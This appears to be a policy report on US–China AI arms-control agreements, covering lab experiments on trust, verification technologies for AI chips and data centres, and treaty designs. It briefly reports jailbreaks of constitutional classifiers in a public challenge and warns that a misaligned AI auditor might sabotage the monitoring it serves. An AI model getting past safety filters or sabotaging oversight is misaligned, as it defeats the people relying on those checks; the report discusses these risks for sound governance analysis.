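Competition removes most of this patience. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) used a similar investment task but gave the whole prize to whoever invested first. In the 2008 version of the paper, 72 students played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, with new rivals each time. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80. In one version of the task, the opportunity lasted about half a minute on average. In the other, it lasted a little over a minute, which made waiting more valuable.

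| Version of the task | Median value at investment, alone | Median value at investment, with two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter-lived opportunity | About 80 | About 66 or 67 |
| Longer-lived opportunity | About 87 | About 66 or 67 |

Students who played alone waited for a higher value when waiting was worth more, but the same change made no significant difference when they had rivals. In the 2009 experiment, people who played alone learned to wait longer with experience. Students in the groups of three instead accepted smaller margins as the rounds went on, after starting out by investing at about 7 or 8 points above their cost.

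These results are relevant to the closing chance for agreement. In an AI race, the investment corresponds to a decisive push in development rather than to signing a treaty, since a government cannot sign a treaty before its rival does. If each government fears that the other will make that push first, better prospects for verification may do little to hold either back. The experiment probably exaggerates the pressure to move first, because the losers got nothing. It also leaves out any shared catastrophe, though in Tan's model such a catastrophe would not slow the race.

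### How far trust recovers

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured something close to the trust loss. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or send to a partner. If they sent it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner could return any amount of it. The partner was fictitious and scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

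Half the participants received a false promise that their partner would return $12, then a second false promise after the first betrayal. The others received no message before either betrayal. Comparing the two groups separates the harm done by a broken promise from the harm done by bad behaviour alone. Before round 3, some participants in each group received a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, or both.

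The table gives the share of participants who sent money, calculated from the earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report. The long-run figures are projections from their statistical model.

| Message before round 3 | No false promises: rounds 3–6 | No false promises: long run | False promises: rounds 3–6 | False promises: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Promise | 85% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
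| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

Trust recovered almost fully after bad behaviour alone, but false promises lowered long-run trust by 37 percentage points. That estimate has a standard error of 17 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. A new promise raised trust in round 3 by 58 points among people who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 among those who had. Apologies made no reliable difference, though Schweitzer and colleagues note that the apologies in their experiment included neither an explanation nor an offer of compensation.

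A partner who made false promises gained about $9 more over the first two rounds than one who betrayed without making any promises. In a longer relationship, the lost trust would have cancelled this gain by about the seventh round. The later loss would not deter a government that expected a breakout to win the race before that point.

In the long run, the two players together would earn $16.72 a round after bad behaviour alone and $12.28 after false promises. They would have $6 if nobody sent money, so adding false promises reduced the gains from trust by about 41%. The worked example assumed a greater loss because it treated a collapse as final. If the parties could return to talks and still get 59% of what waiting is worth, signing early would be worth 52.7, almost the same as the 53.2 for waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether a failed agreement rules out another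 one.

Levine and Schweitzer (2015) later narrowed the finding about deception when they found, across four studies in *Prosocial Lies*, that altruistic lies can increase trust. A government that hides a weapons programme is not lying for its rival's benefit, so the earlier finding is the better guide to how cheating on a treaty affects trust.

Promises also differ in how well they bind the people who make them, which affects the chance of failure. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players in a trust game could send either a bare promise or nothing. Bare promises did much less to increase cooperation than messages players wrote freely. A pledge diplomats copy from a standard text may be similarly weak, although breaking a treaty has legal and political consequences that breaking a promise in a laboratory does not.

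### Small first steps

Other experiments test whether small first steps make larger ones more likely to succeed. In an experiment at Renmin University in Beijing in 2010, 256 people, mostly students, tried to cooperate in groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 points and could give either a set stake or nothing. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. Players could not talk and learned only whether everyone had given.

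The experimenters varied the stakes in the first six rounds. In the next six, every group faced the same high stake, usually 14 points.

| Stakes in the first six rounds | Groups | Groups in which all gave, round 7 | Groups in which all gave, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 18 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 points, then a jump | 18 | 33% | 33% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 points | 18 | 67% | 61% |

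Another ten groups faced high stakes from the start but received a larger participation fee. Their success rate in round 7 was 30%, so the extra money the gradual groups had earned by then probably does not explain their lead.

A player gains on average by giving only if there is at least an even chance, in that player's view, that all the others will give. In the first round, about 60% of players gave when the stake was high and over 90% gave when it was 2. If four people each give with a probability of 60%, all four give 13% of the time, compared with 66% of the time if the probability is 90%. With two governments, both would give 36% and 81% of the time, so a low first stake would still help, but by a smaller factor.

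The size of the later steps mattered too. Among groups that had succeeded in the previous round, over 90% of those whose stakes rose gradually succeeded again at each new stake, but fewer than half did when the stake jumped from 2 to 14. Averaged over the last six rounds, the difference between gradual groups and those that jumped was just short of statistical significance. If the result applies to AI agreements, a promise to notify rivals of large training runs would be poor preparation for a full cap on computing power without intermediate agreements, which the parties may not have time to make.

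Groups also rarely recovered from a failed first step. About 30% of the groups that started at 2 points failed at that level, and groups that failed in one round succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time. The earlier calculation used a 5% chance that a narrow agreement would collapse. If the agreement doesn't affect the chance of the window closing, the chance of collapse must stay below about 7% for the hedge to be better than waiting. If the agreement halves the chance of the window closing, that limit rises to about 19%. Negotiators should therefore choose a first step that each side is almost certain to take.

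The Beijing game leaves out one of the main problems of arms control, because a player who expects the others to give has no reason to hold back. The game resembles the RAND model when the shared danger is large. Small steps have worked less well where players can gain by cheating. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how they divided the stakes between the two rounds. Starting small gave the best results, but cooperation in the high-stakes round was still low. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) used a subsidy to try to revive contributions in groups that had already failed to cooperate. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it at once worked better than raising it slowly.

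Building trust gradually can also lose more than it gains. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) studied long relationships in which one player does not know whether the other is trustworthy. Players raised their trust step by step with partners who reciprocated. But the 2020 version of the paper reports that they sometimes earned less in total than pairs who had to choose between full trust and none, probably in part because small steps postpone the larger gains. In Beijing, following the gradual path would have made a group that was certain to cooperate give up half of its possible gains in the first six rounds. Small steps therefore suit governments that doubt each other but probably both want the agreement. Governments that already trust each other would lose time, and a government that intends to cheat can behave well while the stakes are low.

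### Students and governments

Students in these experiments played for small sums, earning an average of about $3 in Beijing and $20 in the preemption game. Higher stakes and professional advice might prevent some of their mistakes. The Chicago traders followed the theory somewhat more closely than students did, although trading differs from diplomacy. The effect of rivals on timing is the result most likely to carry over to diplomacy, because it follows from the incentives rather than from players' mistakes. The figures for trust are much less likely to carry over, since they depend on how particular people reacted to a stranger.

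Intelligence services could make it easier or harder to restore trust after a betrayal. Participants in the trust experiment saw what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they sent nothing, so they could watch the partner reform without taking any risk. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours recovery. A government whose inspectors have just left a rival's data centres has no comparable view of the rival's behaviour. It may have satellites and informants, but these can also turn up ambiguous evidence that revives suspicion, as seismic readings did with Soviet nuclear tests.

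A participant can decide alone to trust again, but a president may need the Senate's approval, and opponents can present any new agreement as a reward for cheating. Leaders also change, and goodwill between two presidents may fade quickly under their successors. After the first 12 rounds in Beijing, the experimenters mixed all the players into new groups. Those who had built up gradually were at first more willing to give (86% versus 74%), but the difference vanished after one round with partners who did not share their experience.

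The laboratory estimate of the trust loss is probably too low for governments, which have long memories. The trust experiment lasted about an hour and a half and paired people with no shared history. Betrayal may do more harm in an established relationship, and rival governments begin with old grievances. But a new leader can blame the cheating on a predecessor. The United States still signed START II with Boris Yeltsin after his admission about Soviet biological weapons.

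## Technical assessments of verification and negotiation tools

Governments that can check each other's conduct need to trust each other less. The worked example was based on a 60% chance that much better tools for this would arrive, but it did not specify which tools or when. Some tools are ready now, while others need years of work that has barely begun.

### What inspectors must establish

Inspectors must find out what known data centres are doing and whether others exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think any of the six could eventually verify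 compliance by itself, but they expect governments to be able to evade the technical ones until research has advanced substantially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues also find that some methods are more mature than others, and they call for more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept.

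Verification only shows whether a government is following the rules. If a cap on training is too high, a government can comply with it and still build a dangerous system.

### Checking declared data centres

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that this could start at once if governments allowed it. But these inspections show only where the chips are. To learn what the chips are computing, inspectors could read the code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They could instead have the power cut off, which is easy to verify but also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

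Limiting the connections between chips is less intrusive. Training a large system takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a few dozen to a few hundred can run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could do this within a year, without new chips or access to code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach. Strict limits would also obstruct some permitted work, such as generating video.

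Sensors outside the chips might recognise training from its power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using such data have reached 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. A government that wanted to cheat could run its chips at half their usual intensity so that training looked like ordinary use. Training would then take twice as long, but the government might accept the delay. Inspectors could make this kind of cheating harder by first measuring the chips while watching them run an approved program. Such sensors, like the instruments used to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, work much better after the other side has helped to calibrate them.

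In another approach, the operator logs each training run, including its data, settings and periodic copies of the unfinished system. Inspectors pick segments at random and repeat them on a computer both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They need to repeat only a small part of the work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

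Cryptography can keep the data secret during such checks. According to Lawfare, one government can run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong favours records that reveal any tampering and proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

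It is difficult to find a computer that both governments trust, since either could suspect a hidden flaw in the other's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers and compare their results. Taps on the network cables would record all traffic, but the data would stay in the building. The other government would receive only digital fingerprints of the data, and could later require the operator to submit the data matching a random sample of those fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has a similar goal but covers only known data centres, so hidden ones would require other methods.

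False alarms could be a serious problem. A mismatch might result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping one bit. According to a working draft of the system overview, inspectors would screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed to match, a million checks a day would produce about one false alarm daily. The draft warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but that cheats could pass off violations as malfunctions if governments dismissed faults. It does not specify a procedure for settling such cases.

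### Devices attached to chips

A more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a small second processor next to each AI chip, inside a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could log what the chip does, restrict which other chips it communicates with, or stop it when a licence expires. If the device were secure enough, inspectors would not need to know where the chip was.

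Both governments would have to trust the device. In *Part III* of their study of this technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough, because chip makers rush products to market and plan for weaker attackers. They suggest that rivals design the device together and justify each choice to one another. If they can't, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

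Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in 1,000. The table is based on the assumption that inspectors recognise any sabotaged device they examine.

| Sabotaged devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling protects well against a large secret training run because such a run would need many compromised chips. It offers almost no protection against theft, since one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

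### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mainly on chips already under supervision. Finding unsupervised chips is harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and has traced 78% of the worldwide total to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so governments with intelligence services could do better.

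Plan A, the proposal for a joint American and Chinese delay, estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. Even then, the missing 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. At 10,000 per building, they would fill 30 buildings, each about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

Governments can track new chips much more easily than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, three companies make the specialised memory and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a supervised data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Until tracking starts, each year's production adds to the number of chips they might have to find.

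Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

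Whistleblower programmes and interviews can expose any kind of violation, including those that instruments may miss, and need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure, and one with 20 staff only 18%. The real chance may be far lower in a country that punishes informants severely. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, although dozens of facilities took part.

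### Lead times

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to prepare, assuming strong political support.

| Method | What it can show | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Where declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between chips | That declared chips are not training a large system together | Under 1 year |
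| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Under 1 year |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Whether an operator's records are true | 1–5 years |
| Devices added to existing chips | What each chip is doing | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security | What each chip is doing | 2–5 years |
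| AI inspectors | Complex facts about secret data | 1–4 years |

Two years later, the slower methods are mostly still designs or pilot projects. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the company is building a pilot system that repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising, but its claims are modest. The estimates evidently count years of serious work, much of which has not started.

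Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most important for treaties are the least mature. For meters built into chips, he cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. A project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for secure new chips, including the time to replace most old ones.

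The estimates may differ partly because they are based on replacing different shares of the existing chips. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips had meters, chips without meters would still provide half of that power after one year and 6% after four. The shorter time might be enough for an agreement about the largest training runs, but not for one that someone could violate with a small share of the world's chips.

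Other assessments are more hopeful about existing hardware. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya's draft aims for a system that operators could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but nobody has yet met these goals. The difference between months and years matters because, in Gan's main example, cheaper monitoring saves a pause only if it arrives within 19 months.

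### What AI could add

AI might help governments find agreements as well as check them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several such tools, roughly in order of how achievable they are with current technology.

Helping a group discuss a problem is the easiest task for these tools. An AI system interviews everyone privately, identifies where they agree and revises a proposal until most of them can accept it. The Habermas Machine did a version of this in 2024, and Forethought reports that participants benefited.

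In automated negotiation, each side would tell its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would bargain through a neutral AI mediator, which could receive both sides' secrets and propose a deal without revealing them. People can already try this for small matters, such as the temperature of an office, but nobody can yet provide the security that a treaty would require. Even a secure mediator could not always make honesty the best strategy without giving up many good deals. For example, a government might exaggerate its chance of winning an AI race to get a larger share of the benefits.

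AI arbitrators could settle disputes after an agreement is signed. Current language models can perform basic versions of most steps, including reading the contract, collecting documents and explaining a decision. Forethought thinks the models still lack the judgement for important cases and cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the real world. An arbitrator of AI agreements would have to weigh such evidence to decide whether a mismatch in a data centre was a fault or a violation. Its neutrality would also be hard to prove to a government that had lost a case.

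Confidential monitoring, the last tool on the list, would help most with verification. An AI auditor would examine everything in a laboratory, answer a few agreed questions, and state whether anyone had restricted its access or tried to mislead it. Its copy of the data would then be deleted. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits, because a version fit for treaties would have to be extremely reliable. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar "evaluations bot" that could test a rival's AI without leaking its secrets. They warn that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and that a misaligned one might sabotage the system it was meant to protect. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

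If this order is right, AI will make early agreements easier for governments to reach, but those agreements will be nearly as hard to verify as they would be without it.

Forethought worries most about collusion. Confidential tools could help price-fixers, criminal gangs or people planning a coup, and AI companies could use them to cooperate against everyone else. A private channel that lets two companies agree on a safety limit would also let them agree to divide the market. Forethought still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, partly because somebody will probably build it anyway, but it considers the question open.

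### Why checking may get harder

Better instruments might not keep pace with the falling power needs of AI training. The computation required for a given level of AI ability falls roughly threefold each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given result by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need 10 after about 18 months, a level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. A government limited to chips it has already hidden would not benefit from more efficient chips, so the same fall would take a little over two years.

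A government could also try to avoid detection by spreading the work across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and using about six megawatts. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could afford it. They therefore expect that inspectors may eventually have to monitor quite small data centres.

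The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could end at about the time the controls are ready. Finally, AI may strengthen the attackers. Security experts currently treat an operation by about 1,000 skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion as the most serious threat. If AI reaches the level of human experts, a government might deploy the equivalent of 100,000 such people. Software defences could also improve, but hardware already installed in millions of chips would be slow to replace.

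Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of declared ones. They point out that inspectors monitor each declared chip individually, so this monitoring still works when dangerous work needs fewer chips, though it costs more as more facilities come under control. Hidden chips, however, become harder to find. Governments that wait may therefore get better instruments for monitoring the chips they know about while losing track of others.

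The trend would matter less for an agreement that covered only the most capable systems of the day, because those usually need the most computing power and inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. Inspectors could not narrow their search this way under an agreement to keep a fixed level of dangerous ability out of everyone's reach.

### Whether tools come from waiting

These assessments give little reason to expect verification tools to arrive simply because time passes. Baker and colleagues expect progress to come from investment, pilot projects and teams that try to break the designs. Forethought thinks businesses will pay for AI negotiators and arbitrators, but that confidential monitoring will probably need public or charitable money because its benefits are widely shared. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than companies.

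Some tools may come from programmes with other purposes, as spy satellites did. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year. They note that these checks could later help monitor international agreements. But China would have little reason to trust a device the United States had designed to control it, so a treaty might need a new design.

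A government can build a network tap alone, but it needs its rival's cooperation to produce a device the rival trusts, test it in the rival's data centres and calibrate it on the rival's programs. Scher and Thiergart also stress that access can often replace technology. If a government lets inspectors read its code, they need far fewer new tools. An agreement could provide that access and give engineers a definite rule to build compliance checks for. It would not guarantee either, since the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for decades without producing an inspectorate.

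The US and China could start with joint research before signing any limits. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The American and Soviet measurements of each other's nuclear tests in 1988 are a precedent. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that the option exists if governments later want it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could carry warnings, but it does not set a limit for inspectors to verify.

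### A range for the tool chance

The chance that verification tools will be ready therefore depends on what governments do in the meantime. If both governments pay for the work and test the results together, a reasonable estimate is a 50% to 75% chance of having tools by the end of 2031 that can check declared data centres without exposing their secrets. If they leave it to a few companies and institutes, 15% to 35% seems more likely. These figures are judgements, informed by the lead times and by how little has moved beyond pilots since 2024. The chance of reliably finding small hidden clusters is lower, and may fall each year that nobody tracks new chips.

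In the worked example, waiting was worth 10.8 more than signing early when the chance of getting better tools was 60%, but only 4.5 more when the chance was 25%. At 25%, signing early would be slightly better if limits in force during the first period were worth even 5. A government that waits for better tools without funding them therefore gives up most of what it could gain by waiting.

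## Agreement designs that keep later options open

Governments that sign before verification tools are ready can make the agreement easier to change later. They can give it an end date, let a council adjust the numbers, or start with a step so small that little depends on it. Each design has some risk, and much depends on which terms apply if the parties cannot agree on new ones.

### A fixed term and a way out

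In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke asks how a cap on the computing power used for AI training should end. He surveyed eight treaty regimes and found that none lists conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their exit clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

| Treaty | Term | Notice for withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
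| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
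| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power has joined |

Several of these treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Other states may dispute whether this has happened. Many still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

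Finke would raise the cap on training in steps as AI became safer to develop, but he finds no fully satisfactory condition for doing so. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies that expect no renewal can spend the whole term preparing to race. If the cap rose after a period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap where it was could cause an accident. A period without accidents would also reveal little about the systems that the cap had prevented. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with the council, or with each other about which dangers matter.

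A system can pass a technical test and still be unsafe, even though such tests look more objective. Finke describes a trial of constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop an AI system from giving dangerous answers. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking them, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

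Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in force first and settling the question later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

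The fixed term keeps governments from being permanently bound by a bad agreement and gives them time to learn. However, a government that wants the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, but this would not help if the United States or China refused.

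A fixed cap on training computation also weakens during the agreement's term. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after five years a training run at the cap could produce abilities that would have required 243 times as much computation at the start. Finke accepts that a cap alone would not stop progress.

Finke's design lets a party withdraw on four months' notice. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to rival its members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. If no outsider could do this, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Even then, a member might argue under the general law of treaties that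 an unforeseen outside rival had fundamentally changed its circumstances.

Four months is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined. It would also give the remaining members little time to prepare if a major power left.

### Temporary control by the leading country

MacAskill proposes an international project to develop AGI, modelled on Intelsat. An American-led group of countries could start quickly under temporary rules. The United States would have the most power at first, and its partners would have a guaranteed chance to renegotiate.

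The design suits countries that need each other but cannot yet agree on how to divide the gains. It would let the United States keep its lead until it knew what AGI was worth, without requiring partners to accept American control permanently. Several possible partners also have bargaining power, since Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips are essential to the most advanced AI hardware.

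Finke considers a broader global project as a condition for relaxing limits on AI. Some developers say they would like to slow down but fear that competitors would overtake them, and a single project would remove that fear. But he warns that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one member.

Timing is the greatest difficulty. Intelsat's permanent terms took effect nine years after its founders signed the temporary ones. In Gan's model, the leading country completes the final stretch of AI development in only 18 months. If AI developed that quickly and permanent terms took as long as Intelsat's, the temporary rules would govern every important decision, and the partners would have little left to bargain over by the time of the conference.

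Members could tie the renegotiation to a level of AI ability instead of a date, and require the project to stop at that level until they had agreed on permanent terms. Someone would then have to decide when the project had reached that level. If the country with the most votes decided, its partners would again depend on its goodwill.

A project limited to American allies would also leave out China, the main rival. It could settle a dispute among the allies and still intensify the race with China.

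### Limits that tighten without a new treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gives its parties a faster way to change the limits on chemicals it already covers, called an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it.

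The protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, a group of chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992, five years after the protocol was signed, they brought the date forward to 1996. By contrast, the US Senate did not approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty until 16 years after it was signed.

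The procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to limit HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI agreement with the same rules could lower a cap on training quickly, but might need years to add limits on research into algorithms.

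Conditions also favoured the ozone agreement. A few companies made most CFCs and were developing substitutes, so tighter limits became cheaper over time. Scientists could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere without any government's permission. In 2018 they reported that levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Scientists have no comparable way to detect a secret AI training run.

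The United States and China would probably never let other countries outvote them on AI. In an agreement between the two, each would need to consent to every adjustment, but they could agree to adjustments without ratifying each one. They could also write adjustments into the agreement from the start. For example, a cap that fell threefold each year would offset the expected improvement in algorithms. If the estimate of that improvement were wrong, the cap would become stricter or looser than intended, by more each year, so the parties would need a way to correct it.

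### Strict limits that relax later

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start by prohibiting nearly all training of powerful AI, then allow more as it became safe. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
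| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low.

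The parties could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and the draft requires only a small number of countries to approve a change so that the council can act quickly. Even if the thresholds stayed the same, better tools such as tamper-resistant monitors inside the chips would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

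This design protects against AI advancing while governments are still arguing about terms. It also places the heaviest demands on them at the start, when verification is weakest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up benefits from AI, end the United States' technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

The limits could also outlast the need for them. The draft expects the halt to continue, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. Finke notes that the conditions for ending it include an established consensus on alignment methods and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Either leading country could keep the halt in place by refusing to join the project.

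Strict limits can also become too loose. At the current rate of algorithmic improvement, a training run at the upper limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. A limit that fell fast enough to prevent this would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and would then prohibit work that the draft now lets anyone do without permission. The draft's restrictions on algorithm research would help, but research would be much harder for inspectors to observe than data centres.

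### If the parties cannot agree on new terms

| Design | First terms | If later talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finke's fixed term | A cap on training for five years | The cap ends unless the parties extend it |
| Intelsat | Control mainly by the leading country | The temporary rules stay in force |
| Montreal Protocol | A modest cut in emissions | The existing cuts stay in force |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | A near-total halt | The halt stays in force |

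The party that prefers what happens if the talks fail has the stronger bargaining position. Under Finke's design, that is the government that most wants to resume the race. Under the draft halt, it is the government that gains most from keeping AI where it is, such as one that is behind. In Harstad's models, strict terms that continue until the parties replace them work best, provided that everyone complies.

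An end date still has value if it forces the parties to renegotiate. In the worked example, signing early was worth 42.4, assuming a 50% chance of renegotiation and that the weak terms would continue if renegotiation failed. Suppose an end date raises that chance to 80%, but the weak terms may lapse if the parties do not upgrade them. The end date is worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is below about 52%. If it raises the chance of renegotiation only to 60%, the chance of a lapse must be below about 14%. An end date is therefore worth including only if negotiators expect it to make renegotiation much more likely, or if they can make an extension nearly certain.

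### When revision loosens the rules

A revision can weaken rules before they take effect, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The Act was due to impose duties on many high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. The amendment also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

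The European Commission's main reason was that the tools for compliance were late. Standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies would use to show they met the rules, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce them. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Digital rights groups accused the Commission of giving in to industry.

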